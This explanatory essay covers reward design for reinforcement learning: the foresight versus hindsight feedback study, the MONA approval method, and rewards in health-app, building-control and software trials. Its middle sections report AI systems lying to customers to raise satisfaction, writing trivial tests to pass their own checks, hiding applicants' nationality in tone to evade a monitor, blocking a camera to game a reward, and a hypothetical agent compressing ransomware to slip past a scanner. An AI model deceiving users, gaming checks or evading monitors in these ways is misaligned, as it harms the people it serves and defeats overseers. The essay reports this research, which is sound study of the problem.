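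Foresight feedback raised satisfaction but lowered utility as training went on. In the shopping task, Llama-2-7B finished with an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 and an average utility of −0.71, so its customers would have done better to leave the shop. In one conversation, it told a customer that two televisions had 8K when neither did. The model trained with hindsight feedback correctly said none of the televisions had it. That model's satisfaction was only 0.41, but its utility was 0.18. Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern with restaurants and courses.

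Training the chatbots on shopping also affected how they answered unrelated questions. On a set of tests of whether a model makes up facts, the original Llama-3-8B had an average accuracy of 0.44. It scored 0.43 after shopping training with foresight feedback and 0.50 after shopping training with hindsight feedback.

Liang and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people, who shopped in ten scenarios with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Each participant received a requirement, asked about features or prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Participants rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, which gave the regret rate.

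| Average result | Chatbot trained on foresight feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that asked customers to rate each conversation as it ended would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots and, if anything, would have chosen the one that misled people. For that chatbot, Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between customers' immediate satisfaction and their utility.

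The study is limited because the shop was fictional, the researchers assigned the requirements, and a language model supplied all the training feedback. The results show how the two chatbots affected people, but not what chatbots trained on those people's own ratings would have done.

They also show a different failure from the ceiling that Silver and Sutton describe. A ceiling would have stopped the chatbot from improving, but this chatbot got worse the longer it trained, because the rater overvalued a lie. J can be too low for a good action that looks strange, or too high for a bad action that sounds convincing, and reinforcement learning pushes the agent towards actions with a high J. Foresight feedback can therefore make an agent worse as well as limit how much it improves.

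### Why simulated outcomes were enough

Nobody bought a real television during training, yet the simulated outcomes were enough to remove most of the incentive to mislead. Liang and colleagues explain this by asking whose beliefs the feedback depends on. Let s be the true state of the world, including whether the television has 8K, let z be the customer's state of mind after the conversation, and let U be the resulting utility. In simplified notation, the two kinds of feedback estimate

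foresight value = E[U], with s drawn from the customer's beliefs b(s | z),

hindsight value = E[U], with s drawn from the simulator's beliefs P(s).

The chatbot's words change z and therefore b, but they don't change P as long as the designers keep the conversation out of the simulator's input. The conversation then affects what the customer buys, as it should, but not what the simulator predicts will follow from the purchase.

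Suppose a customer wants an 8K television, but the only television on sale lacks 8K. The chatbot claims that it has 8K, and the customer becomes 90% sure of this. If a suitable purchase is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1, the customer expects a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 from buying it. An honest answer leads to no purchase and a value of 0, so foresight feedback favours the lie. Now suppose a simulator predicts the outcome and is wrong one time in five. The purchase that follows the lie then has an average simulated value of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6, while honesty still has a value of 0. The lie would score higher than honesty only if the simulator were wrong more than half the time.

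This tolerance for error also appeared in the experiment. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large simulator with the chatbot's own, less accurate model, Llama-2-7B's utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12 but stayed well above the −0.71 from foresight feedback.

A simulation also has to run for long enough. If it stops after N steps, Liang and colleagues show that its comparison of two courses of action can be wrong by at most

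γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards in one step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 9 for a rater who sees nothing beyond the end of the conversation. It falls to about 3.1 after ten simulated steps and to 0.05 after fifty.

The hindsight feedback relied on simulated outcomes, which are forecasts, so it still judged actions before their real consequences. It fixed the failure anyway because the forecasts no longer came from someone the chatbot could mislead.

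The definition of a grounded reward does not require this kind of independence. A simulator's forecast can be independent of the agent's persuasion without being grounded, and a user's report can be grounded in how they feel even if the agent flattered them into feeling that way. Silver and Sutton blame the failures of human ratings on the absence of consequences, but in the shop, much of the harm occurred because the rater relied on the chatbot for information.

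However, independence doesn't make a simulator's judgments better than the beliefs it is built on. A simulator that reflects what bakers already believe will undervalue the beetroot cake, just as the expert did. The shop was also easy to simulate because its televisions existed only as lists of features. How a particular person's body will respond to three months of training is harder to simulate, because nobody has such a list for it.

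### The case for approval in advance

In the shop, a single misleading conversation caused the harm. Farquhar and colleagues are more concerned with agents that act over many steps and might learn reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way that defeats its purpose. They especially worry about multi-step reward hacking, where the scheme only works if the agent takes two or more steps. AlphaGo could surprise experts without harm because it was rewarded for winning, which was exactly what its designers wanted. When a reward may be flawed, a strategy that the overseer doesn't understand could earn a high reward by being very good or by exploiting a flaw, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

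Penalising the bad behaviour that people notice may make the rest harder to find. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that is trained to make money with a computer and discovers that it can do so by sending ransomware. At first, a scanner catches the malicious code. But if training rewards profit and penalises the agent whenever the scanner raises an alarm, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it.

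MONA changes what each step gets credit for. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises

r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)],

where s is the present state, s′ is the next one and v is the value function. MONA drops the second term and favours the action that maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, a forecast of the action's usefulness. The optimisation is short-sighted, or myopic, and all the foresight comes from the overseer.

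If the user's first day of running brings a reward of −1, an agent that maximized only that day's reward would stay silent. If a coach approves of the running plan and adds 5, the total is 4, and the agent learns to recommend it. The agent could also persuade the user on Monday to strap the watch to a dog, and collect thousands of extra steps on Tuesday. Ordinary reinforcement learning would credit Monday's message with Tuesday's steps. Under MONA, the message earns only its immediate reward plus the coach's score. The coach doesn't have to detect the scheme, only to find the message odd and score it lower than ordinary advice.

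Farquhar and colleagues formalise this with causal diagrams. An ordinary agent choosing an action has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the state, reward and approval of the present step. The MONA agent still has an incentive to mislead the person who approves its actions, so MONA offers no protection against the kind of lie that appeared in the shop. Lindner told Filan that RLHF, which usually scores one response at a time, is already much like MONA.

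### What happened in the MONA experiments

In two experiments, Farquhar and colleagues trained a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, on two-step tasks. They used the same rewards for ordinary reinforcement learning and for MONA, and changed only whether the reward for the second step also counted towards the first.

In the programming task, the model first wrote ten tests for a coding problem. Another model scored the tests for correctness but had no instructions to consider how much of the problem they covered. The first model then wrote a solution and earned a reward for passing its own tests. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, every test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and the agent's program returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent's program sorted the list.

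Over ten runs of each method, the MONA agent earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on held-out tests. The starting point was artificial, because the researchers had told the model to be a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

The other task used fictional loan applications. The model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers built the data so that the "correct" decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

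The ordinary agent averaged more than that, and the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the agent's reward dropped sharply, which showed that it had been using nationality. It had learned to describe English applicants' finances in a more doubtful tone and to consider that tone when deciding. The MONA agent averaged roughly 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference to its decisions.

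In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward. The ordinary agent still encoded nationality in the tone, so avoiding the monitor's penalty doesn't explain the concealment. The researchers suspect that the model already avoided mentioning nationality before this training began.

A third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a small grid where an agent pushes boxes into a hole for 1 point each. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in, so the designers expect one box per episode, but an agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took the final rates from the data Farquhar and colleagues released. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and exploited the reward in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. For the MONA agent, the figures were 0.0%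 and 99.9%. Even when Farquhar and colleagues started MONA training from an agent that always blocked the camera, the agent learned to stop.

Farquhar and colleagues calculated the approval in this experiment from the intended behaviour, so the right answer was built into the "overseer". When they added random errors to the approval, the agent could still perform well without cheating, but it had to look more steps ahead, and it cheated again when it looked too far ahead.

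The most important result for grounded rewards came from a variation on the loan task. The researchers gave each rewritten application to a separate copy of the model that was no longer learning, and used the reward for that copy's decision as the approval for the rewriting step. The agent still optimised only one step at a time, but it again learned to hide nationality in the tone, this time to sway the other copy. MONA's protection therefore depends on the overseer approving a step because it looks sensible, not because of what it led to.

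This seems to contradict the lesson from the shop, and Farquhar and colleagues say they disagree with Liang and colleagues about hindsight. For future systems that greatly exceed human abilities, Farquhar's group thinks it would be safer to keep foresight feedback and give overseers better tools for dealing with misleading single actions.

The two sets of results are compatible, however, because hindsight helps only when the outcome measure is more reliable than the person judging in advance. In the shop, the utility score measured what the customer wanted, at least within the experiment, so information about the outcome made the feedback more accurate. In the loan task, the outcome reward was wrong because it favoured decisions based on nationality, and basing approval on it passed that error on to the first step.

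### How approval in advance can fail

Filan was sceptical that MONA would work in general, and he questioned the programming experiment in particular. Trivial tests are still correct, so a scorer based only on correctness would reward them as much as good ones. Lindner replied that the scoring model had probably also given higher scores to more thorough tests, even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team hadn't tried a scorer that gave no credit for thoroughness. Lindner added that with equal rewards, nothing would push the model towards trivial tests, but Filan pointed out that they are the shortest and simplest to write. MONA's success in this task may therefore have depended partly on the scorer rewarding thoroughness, which its instructions didn't mention.

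Filan also raised an objection that Richard Ngo published in 2020. A rater who approves of a step imagines where it will lead, and can be wrong. Suppose an AI writes the first paragraph of a book. The rater correctly foresees that the book will sell well, but doesn't realise that it will sell because it is effective propaganda for AI. Their approval then rewards the first step of a long scheme, even though the agent optimises only one step at a time.

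Filan said the danger comes from raters who know a middling amount, because the scheme earns approval only from someone who foresees that it will succeed but not how. A rater who can't foresee its success has no reason to reward the first step, and one who foresees both the success and the method will disapprove. Lindner agreed that this could happen but thought it less likely than the other two cases. Neither had data to settle the question.

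Better forecasting can create this problem. Farquhar and colleagues consider an overseer who sets up a prediction market on how much reward a loan decision will earn. Traders might notice the nationality hidden in an application's tone and bet on a high reward without telling anyone why. The overseer would see only the high price and approve. Farquhar and colleagues therefore usually prefer an overseer who judges for themselves how useful a step is. At the cautious extreme, the overseer approves only steps that would help them finish the task on their own, which is safer but rules out more good plans.

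### What MONA costs

MONA is designed to exclude strategies whose value the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a MONA agent will, almost by definition, earn less measured reward than an ordinary one, and that a move like AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible for it to learn. In the programming task, the lost reward came from passing trivial tests, so nothing useful was lost. In Go, where the reward is right, less reward would mean worse play. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on 2025 systems because they thought it more sensible to monitor those systems for reward hacking and fix it when it appeared.

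Lindner expects that MONA could still produce agents well above human level, good enough to automate AI safety research, though he admits it is very hard to say how good they would be. He also thinks that collecting the approval MONA needs would probably take more resources than its simpler optimisation saves.

Designers can trade some of the protection for performance by letting the agent optimise over several steps before approval takes over, or by making each step longer. Lindner suggests using the longest step in which the agent couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up something that people couldn't undo. A coach might approve a fitness assistant's plans a week at a time, and the week's readings could count towards the reward. An agent that controls a company's computers might need approval every few minutes.

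Nobody knows yet how much MONA would reduce performance with realistic overseers. Heath tried to find out in Camera Dropbox by replacing the perfect approval with a learned one. Two simple classifiers estimated the probabilities that an action belonged to intended behaviour and to cheating, and the approval was the first probability minus the second. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval.

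Heath trained that agent for only 1,536 steps, while the original experiments used about a million, and most settings had only one run. The low figure may therefore be due more to too little training than to any disadvantage of learned approval. The absence of cheating is also weak evidence, because an agent that fails at almost everything may not yet be able to block a camera.

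## Turning health, cost and error rates into rewards

Measurements from a watch or an electricity meter have to be converted into a reward before they can replace a rater's opinion. Silver and Sutton write that connected agents will have "no shortage of grounded signals", including health metrics, cost, error rates and energy consumption. They suggest that a neural network could combine such signals into one number. Much of the difficulty is making that number depend on what the agent did rather than on outside factors such as the weather or a bad night's sleep.

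### From a reading to a reward

The designer first chooses an indicator, a quantity that should change as the user gets closer to the goal. For fitness, it could be resting heart rate, which usually falls with training but rises with a fever. The designer then needs an instrument to measure the indicator and a rule for handling gaps in the data. A watch records zero steps whether its owner left it in a drawer or wore it in bed all day. *Off-Policy Estimation of Long-Term Average Outcomes with Applications to Mobile Health* (2019) analyses data from HeartSteps, a series of trials of an app that suggests walks. The analysis leaves out times when participants were travelling abroad or having technical problems.

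The time window determines which consequences the reward measures. HeartSteps counted steps for 30 minutes after each decision about whether to send a suggestion. PEARL, a much larger trial within the Fitbit app, counted them for 24 hours after each prompt (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026, *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*). A 30-minute window picks up the walk that a suggestion prompted and little else, but it gives the suggestion full credit even if the user then skips their usual evening walk. A 24-hour window would catch the skipped walk, but also a day of walking unrelated to the prompt.

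A baseline is the reading to expect without the agent's help. PEARL's reward was the relative change

r = (y − y₀) / y₀,

where y is the number of steps in the 24 hours after a prompt and y₀ is the same person's average over the month before the trial, with separate averages for weekdays and weekends. For someone who normally walks 6,000 steps, an extra 600 earns 0.1. For someone who normally walks 2,000, the same 600 steps earn 0.3. The agent therefore gains most by getting the least active people to move. That may be a sensible priority, but it comes from the division by y₀, and a reward in plain steps wouldn't have it.

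The scale of the reward can also change which advice scores higher. HeartSteps used the logarithm of the step count because step counts are skewed, and a few long walks would otherwise dominate the average. Suppose a suggestion to stretch your legs always leads to 200 steps, while a suggestion to visit the park is equally likely to lead to 50 or 750. The park suggestion has the higher average, at 400 steps. But the average of its logarithms is about the logarithm of 194, so a logarithmic reward favours stretching your legs.

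If the reward uses several signals, the designer also needs a rule for combining them. Take an invented user with a usual resting heart rate of 68 beats a minute, 6.5 hours of sleep and 6,000 steps. From day to day, these readings have standard deviations of 3 beats, 1 hour and 2,000 steps. One day brings 66 beats, 6 hours and 8,000 steps. Adding up the raw changes would make the steps swamp everything else. Dividing each change by its standard deviation, and counting a lower heart rate as good, gives +0.67, −0.5 and +1. With weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the day's reward is

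0.5 × 0.67 − 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.46.

This rule sets how many steps an hour of sleep is worth, though nobody chose that number. With equal weights on sleep and steps, it is 2,000 for this user. It would be 4,000 for someone whose sleep varies by only half an hour, although people who sleep regularly don't necessarily care more about sleep.

Small details of the arithmetic can matter just as much. *DCoPilot* (2026), a project that uses generative AI to adapt data-centre controls, includes a generated reward function with a term for temperature and a term for power:

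1 − |T − T*| / 5 − 0.5 × (total power) / 100,000,

where T is the air temperature and T* is the target. The program then limits the result to between −1 and 1. At a power reading of 100,000, the reward reaches −1 when the air is 7.5 degrees from the target. It is still −1 at 15 degrees, so an agent in an overheated room gets no credit for making it somewhat less hot.

Alternatively, a designer can treat one signal as a limit. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two approaches in a simulated house with a heat pump. The weighted version used the reward −ℓ − wc, where ℓ is energy use, c is the number of degrees outside the comfortable range, and w is the weight on comfort. They scaled ℓ so that both quantities were typically around 1, and tried twelve weights from 0.02 to 2. The constrained version aimed for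 no discomfort. In reinforcement learning, it raised the weight during training while violations continued.

At the largest of the twelve weights, energy use differed by at most 2% among three control algorithms. Switching from a weighted cost to a constraint changed energy use by 7% to 33%. The choice of reward therefore mattered more than the choice of algorithm, yet designers often choose reward weights by trial. Liebeskind and colleagues cite a review of 79 reinforcement learning studies that found 68 reward structures with weights chosen this way.

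### Separating the effect from the outcome

A reward based on a real measurement can still mostly reflect things that the agent didn't cause. In the PEARL trial, the control group received no prompts, but its average rose from 5,660 steps a day before the trial to 6,050 in the first month. Among people whose prompts came from a reinforcement learning algorithm, the average rose from 5,606 to 6,282. Someone comparing only that group's before and after averages would attribute all 676 extra steps to the algorithm, but the control group gained 390 without it. The difference between the two gains is 286 steps, and Lee and colleagues estimated it at 296 using a regression analysis.

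In an early check on the second version of HeartSteps, eight participants averaged 125 more steps in the half hour after a decision time than they had in their first week, before any suggestions arrived (*Personalized HeartSteps*, 2019). The check had no control group, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the suggestions and how much from better weather or the novelty of the app.

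The effect of a suggestion is Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the number of steps the user would take with it and Y(0) is the number without it. We can observe only one of these at each decision time, but we can estimate the average effect by randomising suggestions. In the first HeartSteps trial, participants received a suggestion with a probability of 60% at each decision time. Because suggestions were random, good weather and free afternoons were equally likely at times with and without one. The average number of steps after a suggestion minus the average without one is therefore an estimate of the average effect.

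A learning agent soon stops choosing purely at random and sends suggestions more often when it expects them to work. The analysis can correct for this by weighting each observation by the inverse of the probability of the action taken, so a suggestion that had a 20% chance of being sent counts five times. The correction fails if the probability of sending is 0 or 1, because one of the two options then never occurs. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* that later versions of HeartSteps therefore kept the probabilities away from both extremes, which probably reduced immediate reward somewhat.

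Subtracting an expected reward removes much of the remaining noise. The agent predicts the reward from the history h, before it acts, and learns from the difference

R − E[R | h].

Suppose a user walks 6,000 steps on dry days and 2,000 on wet ones, and a suggestion adds 300 on either. The raw totals after a suggestion are 6,300 and 2,300, which makes suggestions look much less effective on wet days. If the agent predicts 6,000 and 2,000 and subtracts these from the totals, the difference is 300 on both days. The prediction doesn't depend on the action, so subtracting it lowers the score of every option that day equally and can't change which is best.

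A baseline alone can't replace randomisation. If the agent sends suggestions mainly when the user is already heading for the park, and its baseline prediction ignores location, the suggestions get credit for a trip the user was already making. Oralytics, an app that prompts people to brush their teeth, uses a method called action centring to protect against such errors. Its model multiplies the estimated effect of a message by A − π, where A is 1 if the app sends a message and 0 if it doesn't, and π is the probability of sending one. When π is 0.6, this factor is 0.4 if the app sends a message and −0.6 if it doesn't. The factor averages zero in every situation, so a poor prediction of someone's normal brushing doesn't distort the estimated effect.

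### How many days the assistant needs

Randomisation removes bias, but the agent still needs enough data to see the effect through the noise. Suppose the invented user's resting heart rate varies with a standard deviation of σ = 3 beats, and a certain kind of advice lowers it by δ = 1 beat. After n days with the advice and n days without it, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). Researchers commonly want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm. That requires an effect of about 2.8 standard errors, so δ = 2.8σ√(2/n), which gives

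n ≈ 16(σ/δ)² = 16 × 9 = 144.

The assistant would need 144 days under each condition, or more than nine months in total, to answer one question about one user. PEARL planned for 1,392 people per group to detect a difference of 200 steps, which fits the same rule if the standard deviation between people was about 1,865 steps.

An agent can act before it has that much evidence. If it tried each option for 14 days and then picked the one with the lower average heart rate, it would choose correctly about 81% of the time, but that is with only two options to compare.

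The rule assumes that each day is independent of the last, but a cold or a stressful week can raise heart rate for several days. If the correlation between one day's reading and the next is ρ = 0.5, and it halves with each further day, consecutive readings partly repeat the same information. Running each condition as one long block then multiplies the number of days needed by about (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) = 3, to 432 per condition. Alternating the conditions daily reduces the number to about 48 per condition, because a cold then affects both conditions about equally.

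Daily alternation requires far more days when the effects of advice are delayed. Suppose 0.6 beats of the one-beat improvement appear on the day of the advice and 0.4 on the next day. Days with advice are then 0.6 beats better than normal, but days without it are also 0.4 beats better, so the measured difference δ is only 0.2. Because n is inversely proportional to the square of δ, the test needs 25 times as many days, 1,200 instead of 48. Training changes the heart over weeks, so a real assistant would need to alternate in long blocks, which brings back the problem of correlated days.

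Pooling users gets data faster. Ten people can supply 144 days of each condition in about a month, which is enough if the advice works equally well for everyone and the analysis compares each person with themselves. If the advice instead lowers heart rate by an average of 1 beat per minute, with a standard deviation of 1.5 between people, the average is harder to estimate and the study needs about 28 people. Even a perfect estimate of the average would mislead some users, because the advice would raise heart rate in roughly one in four.

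Partial pooling is a compromise, in which the agent starts from the group average and gives more weight to the user's own data as it accumulates. In the simplest version, the weight on the user's own estimate is

τ² / (τ² + 2σ²/m),

where τ is the standard deviation of the effect between people and m is the number of days the user has spent under each condition. With τ = 1.5 and σ = 3, two weeks of each condition give the user's own data a weight of 64%. If people differed less, with τ = 0.5, the weight would be only 16%. Gazi and colleagues describe this as a trade between bias and variance: borrowing from others makes early decisions steadier but pulls them towards the average person.

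### Exercise prompts and toothbrushing

No health app can wait years for a reward, so these systems reward something that happens soon and then try to account for what comes later. HeartSteps did this with a reward of the form

log(steps in the next 30 minutes) + estimated future value.

The researchers included the second term because frequent suggestions can tire people and make later ones less effective. Learning this effect separately for each user would have taken too much data, so they estimated it once from the first trial. Gazi and colleagues note the drawback that the first trial had enrolled healthy but inactive adults, while the next enrolled people with mildly high blood pressure. *Did we personalize?* (2023) reports that the later trial had 91 users.

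Oralytics handled the same problem with a penalty. Its designers describe the reward in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022), by Trella, Zhang and colleagues. An electric toothbrush measures B, the seconds of brushing, and P, the seconds of pressing too hard. The brushing score is

Q = min(B − P, 180),

and the reward is Q − C, where C is the cost of sending a message. The limit of 180 keeps the agent from encouraging people to brush for too long. C applies only when the app sends a message, and only if the user has recently received many. A penalty ξ₁ applies if the user has been brushing well, averaging more than 111, and has received messages at more than half of recent opportunities. A further penalty ξ₂ applies to anyone who has received them at more than 80%.

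Suppose a user who usually brushes well gets a message and then brushes for 130 seconds, 15 of them too hard, so Q is 115. If each penalty were 20 points (an invented figure), the reward would be 115 for a user who had received few messages, 95 for one who had received them 60% of the time, and 75 for one who had received them 90% of the time. The brushing score is grounded in what the user did after the message, but the penalty is prejudged because it contains the designers' forecast that the message will annoy the user. It would be the same if the user enjoyed every message. Trella and colleagues intended the combined reward to raise total brushing quality over the whole trial, and they evaluated candidate algorithms by Q alone.

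The Oralytics trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles. Each patient took part for 70 days. The algorithm made two decisions a day for each patient and updated every Sunday using everyone's data. In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) checked whether the algorithm had learned anything. They simulated the trial 500 times with messages that had no effect in a given situation, and compared the results with the algorithm's estimates from the real trial.

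The evidence that the algorithm had learned held up in some situations. It had learned that an evening message helped people who had been brushing poorly, had received few messages and hadn't opened the app the day before, and that a morning message did not help engaged users who already brushed well. It also seemed to have learned that morning messages helped poor brushers who had received several messages, but simulations without any effect produced results that looked just the same. Trella and colleagues left the question of whether the app improved brushing to a separate analysis.

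A simulation also tested the decision to pool all users. Pooling gave an average brushing score of 69.7, compared with 69.4 for a separate algorithm per person. So 140 decisions were too few for personal learning to do better than pooling, but the difference was very small.

Ordinary system failures can introduce errors into the records that a reward depends on. The Oralytics algorithm crashed twice, and participants' phones used schedules saved earlier. In MiWaves, another trial, a mix-up over who was still enrolled led the system to give one participant the decision meant for another. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) recommends setting fallback rules in advance and logging each failure, since the algorithm could otherwise learn from rewards attached to the wrong actions. Oralytics,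 for instance, stored malformed sensor data but didn't learn from it.

PEARL, the much larger successor to these trials, enrolled 13,463 people between February and June 2024. In one group, the algorithm chose one of six themes for each user's daily prompt, such as planning or the benefits of exercise, and sent it in the morning or the afternoon for 60 days. A second group received random prompts, a third received prompts based on a survey at the start, and the control group received none.

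| Extra steps per day with the learning algorithm | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with no prompts | 296 | 210 |
| Compared with random prompts | 218 | 147 |
| Compared with survey-based prompts | 238 | 135 |

The trial's main tests included the month 2 comparisons with random and survey-based prompts, and both differences were small enough to be due to chance. The comparison with no prompts was statistically significant, but it wasn't one of the main tests. PEARL therefore gives evidence that well-chosen prompts get people to walk a little more, but weaker evidence that the learning produced a lasting advantage over random choice. The analysis also covered only the 7,711 people who met the eligibility rules and had enough data, 86% of whom were women.

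Lee and colleagues suggest that the effect faded because the reward covered only the next 24 hours. Unlike HeartSteps and Oralytics, PEARL had no term for how today's prompt would affect users' interest later on. The algorithm also had to send a prompt every day, so it could learn which prompt worked best but not whether sending nothing that day would have been better. The reward did not include sleep, injuries or heart rate either.

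Other trials leave the size of the benefit uncertain. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for physical activity*, a 2026 review, combined four randomised trials of prompts that adapt to the user. It found an average gain of 534 steps a day, with a 95% confidence interval from −79 to 1,147.

### Heating and cooling

Energy use seems easier to reward, because a meter measures it directly and most building owners want less of it. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known early example, a project by DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane. The agent controlled the chillers at a university and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Its reward for each five-minute step was minus the energy the cooling plant used.

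On its own, that reward would favour switching everything off. The engineers found it very hard to get the people who ran the buildings to specify penalties for breaking a limit, so they kept comfort and safety out of the reward. Instead, the system considered about 100,000 possible settings at each step, predicted their effects, and discarded any predicted to break a limit. It then usually picked the remaining setting with the lowest predicted energy use, and sometimes tried one whose prediction was less certain.

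The engineers alternated daily between the agent and Trane's existing controller to separate the agent's effect from the weather's. The agent saved about 9% of energy at one site and 13% at the other. As in the heart-rate example, one day's treatment can affect the next day's results, here because a building can retain heat, but buildings respond much faster than bodies.

Silver and Sutton also list data-centre cooling among the tasks that reinforcement learning has mastered. Luo and colleagues say their core algorithm was similar to the one Google used in its data centres. However, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts only the two building experiments, and does not accept Google's data-centre system as reinforcement learning without a public primary source. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, finds that evidence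 from real deployments has lagged behind the algorithms, and that sensitivity to reward design remains an unresolved problem.

A more recent experiment put people's comfort into the reward. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, tested two controllers for a month each in an occupied house in Indiana. One used reinforcement learning, and the other used model predictive control, which repeatedly plans ahead with a mathematical model of the house. Both aimed to keep down a cost in dollars over the next 24 hours:

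0.80 × (peak power in kW) + Σ [0.15 × (energy in kWh) + w × |T − T*|],

where the sum runs over the hours, T is the indoor temperature and T* is what the occupants had asked for. The reinforcement learning agent's reward was minus this cost, with w fixed at $3 per degree per hour. One hour at one degree from the target therefore cost as much as 20 kWh of electricity. The researchers had tuned that price by hand in simulations.

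After an adjustment for the weather, the learning agent used 20.9% less energy than a constant temperature setting would have, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6% to 38.3%. Model predictive control saved 18.1%, with an interval from 4.4% to 30.9%, so it's unclear from this experiment which saved more. The learning agent also kept the house cooler, and the occupants reported discomfort three times. Some of its savings may have come from providing less heat.

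A price of $3 per degree didn't prevent this. The agent began by imitating an earlier controller, and the reward changed its behaviour only gradually, through a nightly adjustment to its internal settings. Its penalty for missing the target temperature kept rising over the month. The reward included only the distance from the target, not the discomfort reports.

The nightly adjustment also used the temperatures and energy use the agent had planned instead of the actual values, so by the counterfactual test the reward was a forecast. Measurements affected the reward indirectly, by correcting the agent's model of the house each night, which kept the forecasts close to reality as long as the model was good. So a system may learn from a reward that isn't directly grounded even if it saves real energy and its designers evaluate it with real meters.

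### Errors in software and proofs

Error rates are often noisier than heart rates, but software supplies data much faster. For example, a service might handle 100 requests a second and fail on 1% of them, and a coding agent might propose a change that would reduce failures to 0.9%. Sending each request at random to the old or new version isolates the change's effect, and the reward can be the old version's failure rate minus the new one's.

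A result that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a variance of p(1 − p). The sample-size rule therefore gives

n ≈ 16 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.001² ≈ 158,000

requests for each version. The noise is about 100 times the effect, compared with 3 times for the user's heart rate, yet the service would collect enough data in 53 minutes. The time window still matters, because a fault that slowly fills the computer's memory might not cause a failure for a week.

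Another advantage of programs over people is that a developer can often run the old and new versions on identical inputs from the same starting state. The developer then observes both Y(1) and Y(0) and doesn't have to estimate the effect from averages. Silver and Sutton report that coding agents increasingly rely on execution feedback, the results of running their code, but give no error rates or reward formulas for these agents.

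AlphaProof, their most developed example, has a reward without noise, because checking a proof again gives the same verdict. Because the checks are reliable and take little compute to repeat, learning from very large numbers of proofs is practical. The verdict doesn't depend on whether a theorem is interesting or a proof is easy to follow. It also doesn't show which earlier choice caused an attempt to fail, so mistakes in long proofs remain hard to locate.

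Newer systems such as UI-Mate apply similar checks to messier computer tasks. The delay before the reward is short and the state can be reset, but the reward covers only what the checking program inspects, and an agent may learn to exploit what the program misses.

Physical experiments lack most of these advantages. Silver and Sutton imagine a scientific agent that controls a robotic arm in a laboratory. If the arm's gripper closes without holding its object, the sensors record the failure but not its cause. Gao and colleagues point out that the robot may have used an outdated position for the object, chosen an unsuitable grip or moved too late. Each new attempt takes time and energy, often requires a person to reset the equipment, and may break something.

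### Experimenting on people and equipment

The three kinds of reward differ most in how easily an agent can try things out.

| | Exercise prompts | Heating and cooling | Software and proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Large daily changes in walking and sleep | Weather and the number of people in the building | None in a repeatable check, but large for rare failures in a live service |
| Delay | Hours for steps, months for fitness | Minutes for energy, hours for temperature | Usually short, though some faults take days to appear |
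| Attribution | Randomise prompts or people | Alternate controllers or adjust for weather | Run both versions on the same inputs |
| Cost of a bad trial | Annoyance, injury or a deleted app | Discomfort or worn equipment | Computing time in an isolated copy, failed requests in a live service |

Unlike a coding agent working on an isolated copy, a building agent can't try thousands of bad ideas without harming anyone, but engineers can restrict it to settings they expect to be safe. The cooling agent handed control back to the existing system when it found no safe action, and the heating agent started by imitating a controller that already worked. Both precautions reduce the risk but also make the agent less likely to discover something very different from current practice.

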